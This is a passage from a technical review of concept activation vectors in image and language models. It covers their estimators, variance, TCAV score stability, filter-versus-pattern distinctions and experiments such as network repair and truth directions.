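In Schmalwasser and colleagues' measurements, agreement was not closer in higher dimensions, although their equivalence argument implies that it should be. The two pre-final layers with the most dimensions, in RegNetY and EVA-02-L/14, had the lowest cosines. EVA-02-L/14 also had the highest share of support vectors, yet ConvNeXt-XXL, which had the lowest share, had a higher cosine than EVA-02-L/14. Neither the number of dimensions nor the share of support vectors predicts agreement well across these eight networks, but eight are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in much besides size.

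The two methods can have similar accuracy even when their directions differ. In RegNetY, both classified at least 97% of the test images correctly with directions 48 degrees apart. This is possible whenever a concept changes the activations in more than one way. For example, suppose all comparison activations lie near (0, 0) and all concept activations lie near (2, 2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the sets perfectly, although they are at right angles. A detector's accuracy also depends on its threshold, so it is only an indirect measure of the direction.

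### A noisy baseline

Stochastic gradient descent can stop before it reaches the exact solution of the support vector machine's problem, so the cosines between the two methods may understate how well the mean difference agrees with that solution. Wenkmann and Garreau list the randomness of the fitting and the choice of random images as reasons why CAVs vary.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how similar each method's directions were across the 30 random sets. At the pre-final layer, the average cosine between two directions for the same concept ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 for FastCAV and from 0.12 to 0.45 for the support vector machine, depending on the network. The concept images stayed the same throughout, so these figures do not show how much either method's directions would change with different concept images.

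In RegNetY, two support vector directions computed from different random sets had a cosine of only 0.13 with each other, yet each had a cosine of about 0.68 with the mean difference. Both results can be true only if the comparison between methods used the same random images for both. Because the support vector directions vary so much, the cosine between the two methods, averaged over all pairings of random sets, could not exceed about 0.36. Much of the agreement between the methods therefore comes from the particular images in the sample, not only from the concept.

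These results do not separate the effect of new random images from the effect of randomness in the fitting. Fitting the support vector machine several times to the same images would separate the two. Suppose two such fits had a cosine of 0.81 with each other, and their errors were unrelated to each other and to the mean difference. Each fit would then have a cosine of √0.81 = 0.9 with the noise-free direction, and the measured 0.68 would correspond to a true value of about 0.75. Schmalwasser and colleagues also timed two other solvers but compared directions only for stochastic gradient descent, the fastest of the three.

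### The Fisher discriminant, logistic regression and ridge regression

A smaller experiment, with 30 directions per concept, added other estimators. Schmalwasser and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Mean difference | Support vector machine | Fisher discriminant | Logistic regression | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
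| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| RegNetY | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

RegNetY's figures for the mean difference and the support vector machine exactly match those from its pre-final layer, so its row is probably not an average over layers.

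The Fisher discriminant did worst in seven of the eight networks. It uses the inverse of a covariance matrix that 120 images are too few to determine, and its directions changed greatly with the random set. In RegNetY, ResNet50 and Inception-v3, where it was least accurate, the average cosine between two of its directions was 0.03, 0.08 and 0.13. In ViT-B/16 the average cosine was 0.56, the highest of the eight, and the discriminant beat every other method by at least six points. Even a poor estimate of how the activations vary evidently helped in that network. It is less clear why ridge regression, which uses the same covariance, reached only 0.82 there.

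Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude from the discriminant's poor results that in practice it is necessary to assume equal spread in all directions, which reduces the discriminant to the mean difference. The ridge results suggest regularising the discriminant as an alternative to dropping the covariance. Ridge regression was more accurate than the mean difference in six of the eight networks, though often by only a point, and at least as accurate as the support vector machine in seven.

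Ridge regression, which is also closed-form, took 20 to 56 times as long as FastCAV but was 1.6 to 9 times faster than the iteratively trained support vector machine. Researchers can therefore account for the covariance without iterative training, at a speed between those of the two methods the experiment compares.

The same experiment supports the view that the support vector machine was an unusually noisy baseline. In RegNetY, the average cosine across random sets was 0.13 for the support vector machine, but 0.70 for logistic regression and 0.68 for ridge regression. The mean difference was more stable than any of the trained classifiers, with values between 0.75 and 0.91.

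### Where the two methods fail

Averages over concepts and layers hide some large differences in accuracy. FastCAV was more accurate for 43.6% of the directions and the support vector machine for 36.9%, and they tied on the rest. The accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the directions, with FastCAV ahead for 1.8% of all directions and the support vector machine for 1%.

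The most striking disagreement is in ViT-B/16, after the tenth encoder layer, where the support vector machine reached 95% accuracy for one concept and FastCAV 55%, hardly better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute such failures to unequal spread, with the means of the two sets close together compared with how far the sets extend.

An example with two coordinates can reproduce these numbers. Suppose the coordinates are normally distributed and uncorrelated within each set, with standard deviations of 8 and 0.1, and the concept shifts the first by 2 and the second by 0.33. The mean difference, (2, 0.33), relies almost entirely on the first coordinate. The average scores of the two sets are then about 0.26 standard deviations apart, and the accuracy is 55%. Along the second coordinate alone, they are 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the accuracy is 95%. A classifier can learn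 to ignore the noisy first coordinate, but the mean difference gives it the most weight because it has the larger shift.

FastCAV's more frequent large wins need a different explanation. The classifier may have converged poorly, or it may have overfit the 120 images. Which method does better also depends on the data. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who usually used 500 images per set, got better separation with a support vector machine in three other image models.

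### Chest X-rays

To test the method outside everyday photographs, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection and computed directions for concepts such as "pleural fluid" and "heart size" in each of the network's four main blocks. An automatic labeller extracted the concepts from the radiologists' reports.

| Method | Seconds per direction | Accuracy | Cosine across random sets |
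|---|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 0.006 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Support vector machine | 0.439 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 6.370 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The methods have nearly equal average accuracy, but they differ on individual concepts. In the third block, FastCAV was the most accurate method for 6 of 16 concepts. For "cephalization", a change in the blood vessels of the upper lungs, FastCAV reached 0.72, while the support vector machine and sparse logistic regression, which uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero, both reached 0.80. For "blunt", FastCAV reached 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the support vector machine and 0.59 for sparse logistic regression. The mean difference works about as well as the classifiers on average, but the results don't include cosines between the methods' directions, so they don't show whether it finds the same direction.

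Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried a comparison set of X-rays whose reports explicitly ruled the concept out. They expected this set to give higher accuracy than random X-rays, but accuracy fell for all three methods. They suspect a problem with how they sampled these images.

### Explanations built on the directions

Schmalwasser and colleagues released FastCAV as a replacement for the default classifier in Captum, so that existing TCAV analyses can use it without other changes. To check whether conclusions would change, they repeated experiments by Kim and colleagues on GoogLeNet. Both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged" for the class "ladybug", especially in later layers. Both also ranked "red" as the most important colour for ladybugs and fire engines, and linked "blue" to police vans and "striped" to zebras. FastCAV's scores usually varied less between runs.

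Similar TCAV scores are weak evidence that the directions match, because TCAV records only whether each image's class score would rise or fall. If the gradients, projected onto the plane of the two directions, are spread evenly over all angles, the directions give opposite signs for a share of the images equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. That share is 18% for an angle of 33° and 27% for 48°. Two TCAV scores can be equal even when the methods disagree about a quarter of the images, because images that count only for the first direction can offset those that count only for the second.

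Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the concept "dog" and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using several methods that included a logistic classifier, the mean difference and a direction fitted to the outlines of the objects. The methods' scores rose and fell together across the classes, and most of the remaining difference was a small constant shift. The score can still be unreliable for concepts with little influence on a class, however good the direction is. Schnoor and colleagues show that when an image's sensitivity is close to zero, tiny changes in the CAV can reverse the sign of that sensitivity, even with a large sample.

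Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) goes a step further and finds the concepts itself. It cuts images of one class into regions of several sizes, groups similar regions into concept sets, and ranks the sets by their TCAV scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran it on Inception-v3 with both kinds of direction:

| Class | Concepts found with FastCAV | Concepts found with support vector machine | Highest TCAV score, FastCAV | Highest TCAV score, support vector machine |
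|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionfish | 22 | 24 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Zebra | 19 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Police van | 24 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The leading concepts looked alike. Striped patches, for example, were important for lionfish with both kinds of direction. But ACE groups the regions before it computes any direction, so some of this resemblance comes from the procedure itself. For the four leading concepts of each class, FastCAV's score was higher at every rank, by 0.05 on average. Noise in the support vector directions could explain this difference, because random errors make the signs less consistent and pull the score towards 0.5.

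### Following concepts during training

The last experiment uses FastCAV for an analysis that would be impractically slow with a support vector machine. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet50 from scratch for 90 epochs. After each epoch, they computed texture directions at the end of each of the network's four blocks, using 100 random sets per texture. For the 40 textures in their ranking, that makes 1.44 million directions. At the average ResNet50 speeds from the comparison with ridge regression, computing them one after another would take about six and a half hours with FastCAV and 48 days with the support vector machine.

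The directions became more accurate as the network learned to classify images, and both accuracies jumped when the training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth. Textures were easier to detect in the early and middle blocks than in the last one, which agrees with earlier work on where networks represent textures. The mean difference can miss a concept that a trained classifier would find, so low accuracy in this experiment does not prove that the information was absent.

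Schmalwasser and colleagues also ranked the textures by their accuracy over the whole of training, so a high rank means a texture became detectable early and stayed detectable. The order changed considerably between blocks. The texture that ranked first in the first block came 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top in every block.

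## How much does the direction move when the examples change?

An estimated concept direction depends on which photographs are in the two sets. If a second analyst collects 60 other striped photographs and 60 other random ones, the same formula returns a different vector. This variation shrinks as the sets grow, and a short formula gives its size for the mean difference. But if the comparison set biases the direction away from the concept, larger sets do not correct the bias.

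### The variance of the mean difference

If the examples are random draws, the direction vector computed from them is random too. Wenkmann and Garreau measure its variability by adding up the variances of its d entries. This total equals the average squared distance between the vector and its mean, and it is zero only if every draw of examples gives the same vector.

Let C_c and C_r be the covariances of the concept and comparison activations. The average of n independent draws has covariance C/n. The two sets are independent of each other, so their covariances add:

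Cov(m) = C_c/n_c + C_r/n_r.

Schnoor and colleagues derive the same formula. Writing V_c and V_r for the sums of the diagonal entries of C_c and C_r, the total variance is

V = V_c/n_c + V_r/n_r.

The formula holds for any distribution with finite variances. Adding random examples, which are easy to collect, lowers V only up to a point. With 60 concept examples and equal spread in both sets, going from 60 to 120 random examples lowers V by a quarter, and no number of additional random examples can lower it by more than half. For a fixed total number of examples, V is smallest when n_c/n_r equals √(V_c/V_r), so the more varied set should be larger.

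Since only the orientation of a concept direction matters, V has to be compared with the squared length of the true mean difference, L². FastCAV's shorter vector, for example, has a smaller variance than the mean difference, but its orientation is no steadier. When the errors spread over many dimensions, they are nearly at right angles to one another and to the true difference. Two estimates from entirely separate examples then have a cosine similarity of about

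L² / (L² + V).

In the earlier example with 60 images per set, 100,352 dimensions of variance 1 and means 20 apart, L² is 400 and V is about 3,345. The cosine between two analysts' directions would be only 0.11. They would need about 2,100 images per set for each estimate to have a cosine of 0.9 with the true difference.

If the analysts shared their concept images and changed only the random ones, the cosine would be 0.55 instead of 0.11, because both estimates would contain the same error from the concept set. FastCAV's similarity of 0.64 to 0.86 was also measured by changing only the random images, so it probably overstates how well two independent analysts would agree.

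### When only the random examples change

Wenkmann and Garreau analyse the case in which the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random examples, N, grows. The variance of the mean difference is then V_r/N, so doubling N halves it exactly.

Logistic regression has no such formula, and the result for it needs four assumptions. The random activations must surround the concept mean and have no heavy tails, as in Owen's limit. The offset b must also decrease as −log N, and the fitted vector must approach a fixed limit. Under these assumptions, the difference between the fitted vector and its limit, multiplied by √N, approaches a Gaussian distribution. With one further technical condition, the variance of the fitted vector falls as 1/N.

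The argument starts from the gradient of the penalised loss, which is zero at the fitted vector. At the limiting vector, the gradient is not quite zero, because it contains an average over N random examples that differs from its expected value by order 1/√N. Dividing this error by the curvature of the loss gives the distance between the two vectors, so the distance is also of order 1/√N and its square is of order 1/N. The theorem assumes that the vector converges and derives how fast, so it is not independent evidence that the vector from a given classifier converges.

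Their theorem for the hinge loss has a larger gap. It uses the average loss over all examples, so the fixed set of concept examples makes up a shrinking share of that average as random examples are added. In the limit, the objective depends only on the random examples. The theorem describes how quickly the vector settles, but it doesn't show that the limit is related to the concept.

To test the theory, Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 vectors, each with a fresh sample of random examples, and repeated the procedure ten times. The image concepts were "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For text, they used lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT. For tabular data, they used the concepts "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.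 They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variances. The table gives the values of these curves at N = 10 and N = 300.

| Layer | Logistic regression | Hinge loss | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, second block | 0.87 → 0.13 | 0.79 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.03 |
| ResNet50, third block | 0.62 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.01 |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | 0.52 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
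| Income network, first hidden layer, "male" | 0.96 → 0.30 | 0.93 → 0.49 | 1.02 → 0.14 |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N for every method. A pure 1/N decline would reduce it to a thirtieth of its starting value between these two values of N. The variance of the mean difference falls to close to a thirtieth in three of the four rows. For logistic regression it falls to between a third and an eighth, and for the hinge loss in ResNet50 only to about two thirds. Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the fitted constant b, which adding more random examples does not remove. Randomness in stochastic gradient descent is one possible source. Changing the random starting point made almost no difference for logistic regression on the income data, but that test did not cover the hinge loss.

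If the vectors have length 1, as the size of these variances suggests, the average cosine between two independent vectors is 1 minus their variance. In the second block of ResNet50 with 300 random images, the average cosine would then be about 0.97 for two mean differences, 0.87 for two logistic directions and 0.50 for two hinge-loss directions.

The variance also fell as N grew in further tests on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and the small language model SmolLM2. On the income data, a stronger penalty made the logistic regression direction vary less, as expected if the penalty moves it towards the mean difference. The mean difference also had the lowest variance for any given computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the mean difference, with as many random examples as the budget allows, to anyone who needs a stable direction.

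A separate experiment varied the number of concept examples while keeping the protocol for the random examples fixed. Larger concept sets generally gave steadier directions in all four kinds of data, as expected from the term V_c/n_c.

### How many examples are enough?

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested how estimators changed as the number of examples per set varied from 10 to 500, using the image model SigLIP and face photographs from CelebA. The mean difference and the other estimators built from averages settled at around 300 examples. Support vector machines and logistic regression were still improving at 500, both in AUROC and in how distinct their directions for different concepts were. The number of examples needed depends on the task. On ImageNet-W, which overlays photographs with a transparent text watermark, the estimators built from averages settled at 50 to 100 examples.

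Faces plausibly require more examples than the watermark, because a facial attribute comes with differences in age, pose and sex, while the watermark is the same kind of change in every image. The classifiers also have more to estimate, because they use the spread of the activations as well as the averages. SigLIP's representation has 768 dimensions, so 500 examples per set only just exceed the number needed for an invertible covariance estimate.

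Although the mean difference settled early, it scored lower than the support vector machine on these faces, with an average AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.91 at 500 examples per set. More examples would make the mean difference steadier but would probably not close that gap, because its AUROC had already levelled off.

### Why the TCAV score can stay unstable

A steadier direction does not guarantee a steadier TCAV score, because the score uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity to the concept. The variance of the sensitivity itself does fall as 1/N, like that of the direction, because the sensitivity of one zebra photograph to "striped" is the dot product of the direction with a fixed gradient.

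In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one photograph as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N now stands for the whole sampling budget. The probability of a positive sign is

Φ(√N μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ/σ is 0.1, the sign is positive in 84% of runs with N = 100 and in 98% with N = 400. If μ/σ is 0.01, it is positive in only 58% of runs with N = 400, and reaching 98% takes 40,000 examples. If μ is exactly zero, the sign is a coin flip for every N.

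Wenkmann and Garreau use the term "borderline points" for photographs whose sensitivity is near zero. Averaging over the class doesn't cancel their errors, because every photograph in the class is scored with the same vector. If 30% of the zebra photographs are borderline and have similar gradients, a small turn of the vector can change all their sensitivities from negative to positive and raise the TCAV score from 0.5 to 0.8.

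In many of the experiments, the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off, at values that differed widely. For logistic regression in the second block of ResNet50, the remaining standard deviation of the score was about 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion. It was 0.15 in BERT's fourth encoder layer and 0.31 for "male" in the income network with the hinge loss.

Borderline points probably explain only part of the remaining instability with logistic regression. In the same BERT layer, the fitted curve for the mean difference falls almost to zero, so some of the instability may come from the classifier, whose direction had not fully settled either. Exactly neutral photographs should also be rare, so for most classes the variance would eventually vanish, though perhaps only with far more examples than anyone would collect.

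### A smooth score instead of a sign

The usual remedy is to average the TCAV score over several runs, each with a different random set. With s independent runs, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the average score became steadier as they divided 2,000 random images into more subsets. They therefore recommend one large sample for a stable direction and several runs of modest size for a stable TCAV score.

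Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the examples across several runs makes each run noisier and pulls the expected score towards 0.5. For a photograph with μ/σ = 0.1 and a budget of 400 examples, a single run gives a positive sign with probability 0.98, while five runs of 80 examples have an expected score of 0.81. The variance of their average is 0.030, against 0.022 for the single run, so in this case splitting makes the score less accurate and less stable. Averaging helps most when the photograph is close to neutral.

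The alternative, α-TCAV, computes one direction from all the available examples and replaces the sign of the sensitivity S with Φ(αS). A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about ½. Increasing α makes the transition from 0 to 1 steeper, so the score approaches that of ordinary TCAV. As α shrinks toward 0, the value for every photograph approaches ½.

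They single out two values of α. The first is √N/σ, which turns the score into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the observed one and no prior preference for any value of μ. The second is √(N/(s − 1))/σ, which gives the same expected score as averaging s runs. Its variance is never larger, because it equals the average that the s runs would give over all the ways they could have combined into the same overall direction. For a neutral photograph, the saving is about a third:

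| Score for a photograph with μ = 0 | Variance |
|---|---|
| Sign from one run | 0.25 |
| Average of signs from five runs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV, matched to five runs | 0.03 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated as a probability | 0.08 |

None of these variances falls as N grows, because both recommended values of α rise with √N, which exactly offsets the shrinking noise in S. The smooth score of a neutral photograph settles at ½ only if α stays fixed, and a fixed α no longer has either interpretation. So α-TCAV reduces the instability at neutrality but does not eliminate it.

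One value of σ is not enough for a whole class, because the noise differs between photographs. Schnoor and colleagues divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation τ, where τ² = zᵀ Cov(m) z and z is the photograph's gradient. For the mean difference, one can calculate τ² without storing a d × d matrix by computing z · a for every example, dividing the variance within each set by the size of the set, and adding the two results.

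The experiments used photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples, and new examples were drawn 250 times for each setting. The matched version of α-TCAV closely reproduced the average of five runs with lower variance, while ordinary TCAV was the least stable. The scores' ranking of the concepts hardly changed. The smooth score therefore adds little for an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most. It is more useful for deciding whether a weak effect is real. The guarantee of lower variance assumes Gaussian noise with a known covariance, which the analyst has to estimate in practice.

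### A stable direction can be wrong

For a target direction u, the average squared error of an estimate m is

E‖m − u‖² = ‖E[m] − u‖² + V.

Adding examples reduces only V, because the first term depends on which populations the analyst samples from, not on the number of examples.

In the bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues compared their scores with two reference directions for each attribute. The first is the average of all birds with the attribute minus the average of all birds without it. This direction partly reflects species, because attributes are more common in some species than in others. The second is the same difference calculated within each species and then averaged over species. Some of the smooth scores moved slightly further from the second direction as the budget grew, although their variance fell. With less noise, the scores matched the first direction more closely, including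 the part due to species.

Changing the comparison set changes the direction just as directly. In the six-photograph example, the means were (7, 4) and (1, 1), so the mean difference was (6, 3). With a comparison set whose mean was (5, 0), the difference would be (2, 4), which is 37 degrees from the original direction. Both directions could have a variance near zero.

The direction also depends on where the concept images come from. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 paper by Ramaswamy and coauthors, who found that directions for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity when they come from different image collections. Repeating the fit with new random sets, as Kim and colleagues do in their significance test, does not detect this problem if every set comes from the same collection, because the runs share the same bias and produce similar directions.

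### Deliberately chosen comparison sets

If the comparison set can turn the direction, someone could choose the set to obtain a particular explanation. Schnoor and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2025 paper, which calls the choice of comparison examples "rather arbitrary". They demonstrate a worst case on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each of three classes, they choose a sign that the sensitivities should avoid. An optimiser then searches for a vector that gives the unwanted sign to as few images as possible, using a smooth approximation of that count because the count itself cannot guide a gradient-based search. Two choices of signs gave visibly different distributions of sensitivities for the same network and layer, and therefore different TCAV scores.

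This attack changes the vector directly rather than changing the photographs used to compute it. To make the mean difference point along a chosen vector w, an attacker would need comparison images whose average activation is μ_c − kw for some positive number k. Such images may not exist for every w, and Schnoor and colleagues do not test how close an attacker could get by selecting real photographs from a large collection. Their result shows how far an explanation can move if the attacker controls the direction completely, so it is an upper limit on the effect of manipulating the comparison images.

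Testing accuracy on held-out images might not reveal such a set, because the attacker would have chosen comparison images that differ from the concept images along w, so w could separate the two sets well. A reader could detect the manipulation by recomputing the direction with comparison images from another source, but only if the analyst published the original set or at least described how it was chosen.

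## Does the direction represent the concept or only separate the examples?

A direction can separate striped photographs from random ones and still differ greatly from the direction in which stripes move the activations. Researchers who trained classifiers on brain recordings had the same problem. They distinguish a filter, the weight vector that best extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, the direction in which the signal moves the measurements. The mean difference estimates a pattern, while a trained classifier tends to learn a filter. Which vector is closer to the concept depends on how the two sets of examples differ apart from the concept.

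### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, start with two recording channels, one that measures a brain signal plus a heartbeat and one that measures only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves the brain signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The signal changes only the first channel, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second channel contains none of the signal, but the filter gives it as large a weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the heartbeat.

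A device that reads a paralysed patient's intentions needs the filter, but a surgeon who has to avoid damaging a brain function needs the pattern, because relying on the filter could lead the surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

In another of their examples, both classes are Gaussian with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and covariance

C = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The mean difference is (3, 0), so the second channel has the same average in both classes. But the Fisher discriminant C⁻¹m points along (1, 2), 63 degrees from the mean difference, and puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first. It is also the better detector, since its scores have a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

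Haufe and colleagues prove that the covariance of the data converts any linear filter into the pattern of the signal it extracts. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to C_total w, where C_total is the total covariance. For the Fisher discriminant, the within-class covariance already gives

C C⁻¹ m = m,

and the total covariance, C + q m mᵀ, gives

(C + q m mᵀ) C⁻¹ m = (1 + q mᵀC⁻¹m) m.

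Both products point along the mean difference. In the example, C(1, 2) = (0.42, 0), which has no component in the second channel.

For other filters, any noise left in the scores also enters the pattern, because the product C_total w is the covariance between the activations and the filter's scores. In the example, using only the first channel as the filter makes the conversion give (3.27, −0.30), about 5 degrees from the true pattern. Pattern-CAV avoids this error by using the labels instead of the scores.

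Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings from 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor that overlapped with it in some channels made up 60%, and other noise made up the rest. They fitted logistic regression to 1,000 samples in each of 100 datasets. Without a penalty, the weights had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. A penalty on their squared length raised this to 0.76, which fits the earlier result that a stronger penalty turns the weights towards the mean difference. Converting the weights raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the label, which is proportional to the mean difference, did equally well.

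The filters had large weights in one corner of the channel grid, where only the distractor was active. These weights were so consistent across the datasets that they would have passed a significance test, so a direction can be stable and still be a filter.

The conversion also works in reverse. An analyst who has estimated a pattern m from clean data can get a detector suited to the noise in new data by calculating C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance of the new data. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas likewise give each concept in an image network two directions, one for encoding it in the activations and one for decoding it.

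### Image networks with a known direction

Pahde, Weber and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to CAVs in *PATCLARC*, the first version of their work on Pattern-CAV. They simulated two classes in two dimensions and added an artefact, a feature irrelevant to the task, to some examples of one class. When the noise was correlated, removing the artefact along a support vector machine's direction could push those examples across the boundary between the classes. Removing it along the pattern moved them close to clean examples of their own class.

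A later version, from 2025, adds proofs that a classifier's weights can differ from the concept direction in two ways. One is a change of scale. Suppose a concept shifts two coordinates by (1, 1) and the noise is equal in both. Tripling the first coordinate changes the shift to (3, 1). The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression change from (1, 1) to (1/3, 1), because a smaller weight compensates for the larger coordinate. The classifier's scores stay the same, but its weights are now 53 degrees from the concept's shift.

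Correlated noise is the other. Let the concept shift activations along the first axis, and let a noise source with variance 1 act along (sin τ, cos τ), on top of noise with variance σ² in every direction. The weight vector with the least noise for a given shift is

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, this vector is (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees from the concept. As σ² shrinks, the angle between the vector and the noise source approaches 90 degrees, while the expected pattern stays on the first axis.

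This error can change the result of a TCAV analysis. Pahde and colleagues built a linear model whose output did not depend on a concept, so the correct sensitivity was zero. The pattern gave zero at every noise angle, while the support vector machine's direction gave a sensitivity that varied with the angle, although the model never changed.

They then tested three image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, using concepts they had inserted themselves so that the true direction would be known. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, and changed the brightness of 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a bone-age dataset. They defined the true direction as the shift in activation between the same image without and with the artefact. Patterns generally had a higher cosine similarity with this shift than the weights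 of lasso, logistic or ridge regression or a support vector machine, although the classifiers separated the examples better. This definition somewhat favours patterns, because the mean difference estimates an average shift, but it is appropriate for studying how a concept changes the activations.

One test of TCAV used generated cartoon birds in ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and all other parts varied at random, so a network could classify the birds only by using the defining part. A correct TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the patterns gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifiers' directions did not. In ResNet18, every method did. In that network, sensitivity to a part spreads over the whole image, which may make noise away from the part less harmful.

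The largest differences came when Pahde and colleagues used the directions to repair networks. A network trained on the altered skin images learns to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. To correct this, they continued training with an extra penalty equal to the squared dot product of the concept direction and the gradient of the network's output. This penalty discourages the network from responding to the artefact. The table gives the accuracy on test images that all contain the artefact.

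| Network and artefact | Before correction | Support vector machine | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The pattern did better in five of the six cases. Pahde and colleagues suggest that in the sixth, other useful signals may have correlated with the brightness direction. The correction also reduced accuracy on clean images in some networks. In ResNet18 with timestamps, this accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern, but only to 0.82 with the support vector machine.

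The differences were smaller for artefacts that were already in the skin photographs. With rulers in VGG16, the support vector machine raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.74 and the pattern raised it to 0.79. With skin markers, neither changed accuracy. These tests are less exact because the researchers had to cut the artefacts out of other photographs and paste them in. Pahde and colleagues recommend patterns for TCAV and for repairing networks, but think a classifier's weights may be better for detecting a concept.

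### The argument from truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023) drew the same distinction in *The Geometry of Truth* while studying language models. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and looked for a direction that represented truth. Their argument against logistic regression assumes that activations also vary along another feature, which is unrelated to truth but whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction.

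Suppose truth shifts an activation by (1, 0), and another feature shifts it by s × (1, 1), where s ranges from 0 to 3 in both true and false statements. The false statements lie on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3), and the true ones on the line from (1, 0) to (4, 3). If the average of s is the same in both sets, the mean difference is (1, 0), the truth direction. The direction that separates the two sets by the widest margin is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the truth direction. Along (1, −1), every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores 0, while along (1, 0) the scores overlap. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would not change truth alone, because it equals two units of truth minus one unit of the other feature.

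Marks and Tegmark call the mean difference a mass-mean probe. They use it unchanged, as a pattern, on new kinds of statement, where the noise may differ. They multiply it by the inverse covariance only when the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, so that the noise is known. This gives the Fisher discriminant, which is a filter.

*The Geometry of Truth* tested the directions by shifting the model's activations along them while it judged statements, which made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The mean difference classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and its directions had more effect on the model's output. This result helped establish the mean difference as a method in language model research.

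### When the mean difference absorbs another concept

The argument depends on the other feature having the same average in both sets. If another concept is more common in the concept set, the mean difference includes it. Let v be the shift due to the concept and u the shift due to the other one, which is present in a share p_c of the concept examples and p_r of the comparison examples. If the shifts add up, then

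m = v + (p_c − p_r) u.

Suppose smiling shifts a face's activation by (1, 0) and makeup shifts it by (0, 4). If 80% of the smiling faces wear makeup and 40% of the others do, the mean difference is (1, 1.6), which is 58 degrees from the direction for smiling.

A classifier can do much better here because makeup also varies within both the smiling and non-smiling groups. With noise of variance 0.25 in each coordinate and sets of equal size, the within-class variance is 0.25 along the first coordinate and 3.45 along the second. The Fisher discriminant divides the mean difference by these variances and gives (4, 0.46), which is less than 7 degrees from the smiling direction. In the brain-recording example, the same step moved the direction away from the concept.

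The correction works only if each set contains faces with and without makeup. If every smiling face had makeup and no other face did, makeup would not vary within either set. The mean difference and the discriminant would then both point along (1, 4), 76 degrees from smiling. Converting a filter into a pattern doesn't correct for such correlations either. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern for one brain process will also highlight the channels of any process correlated with it.

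### Faces, skin and watermarks in SwordBench

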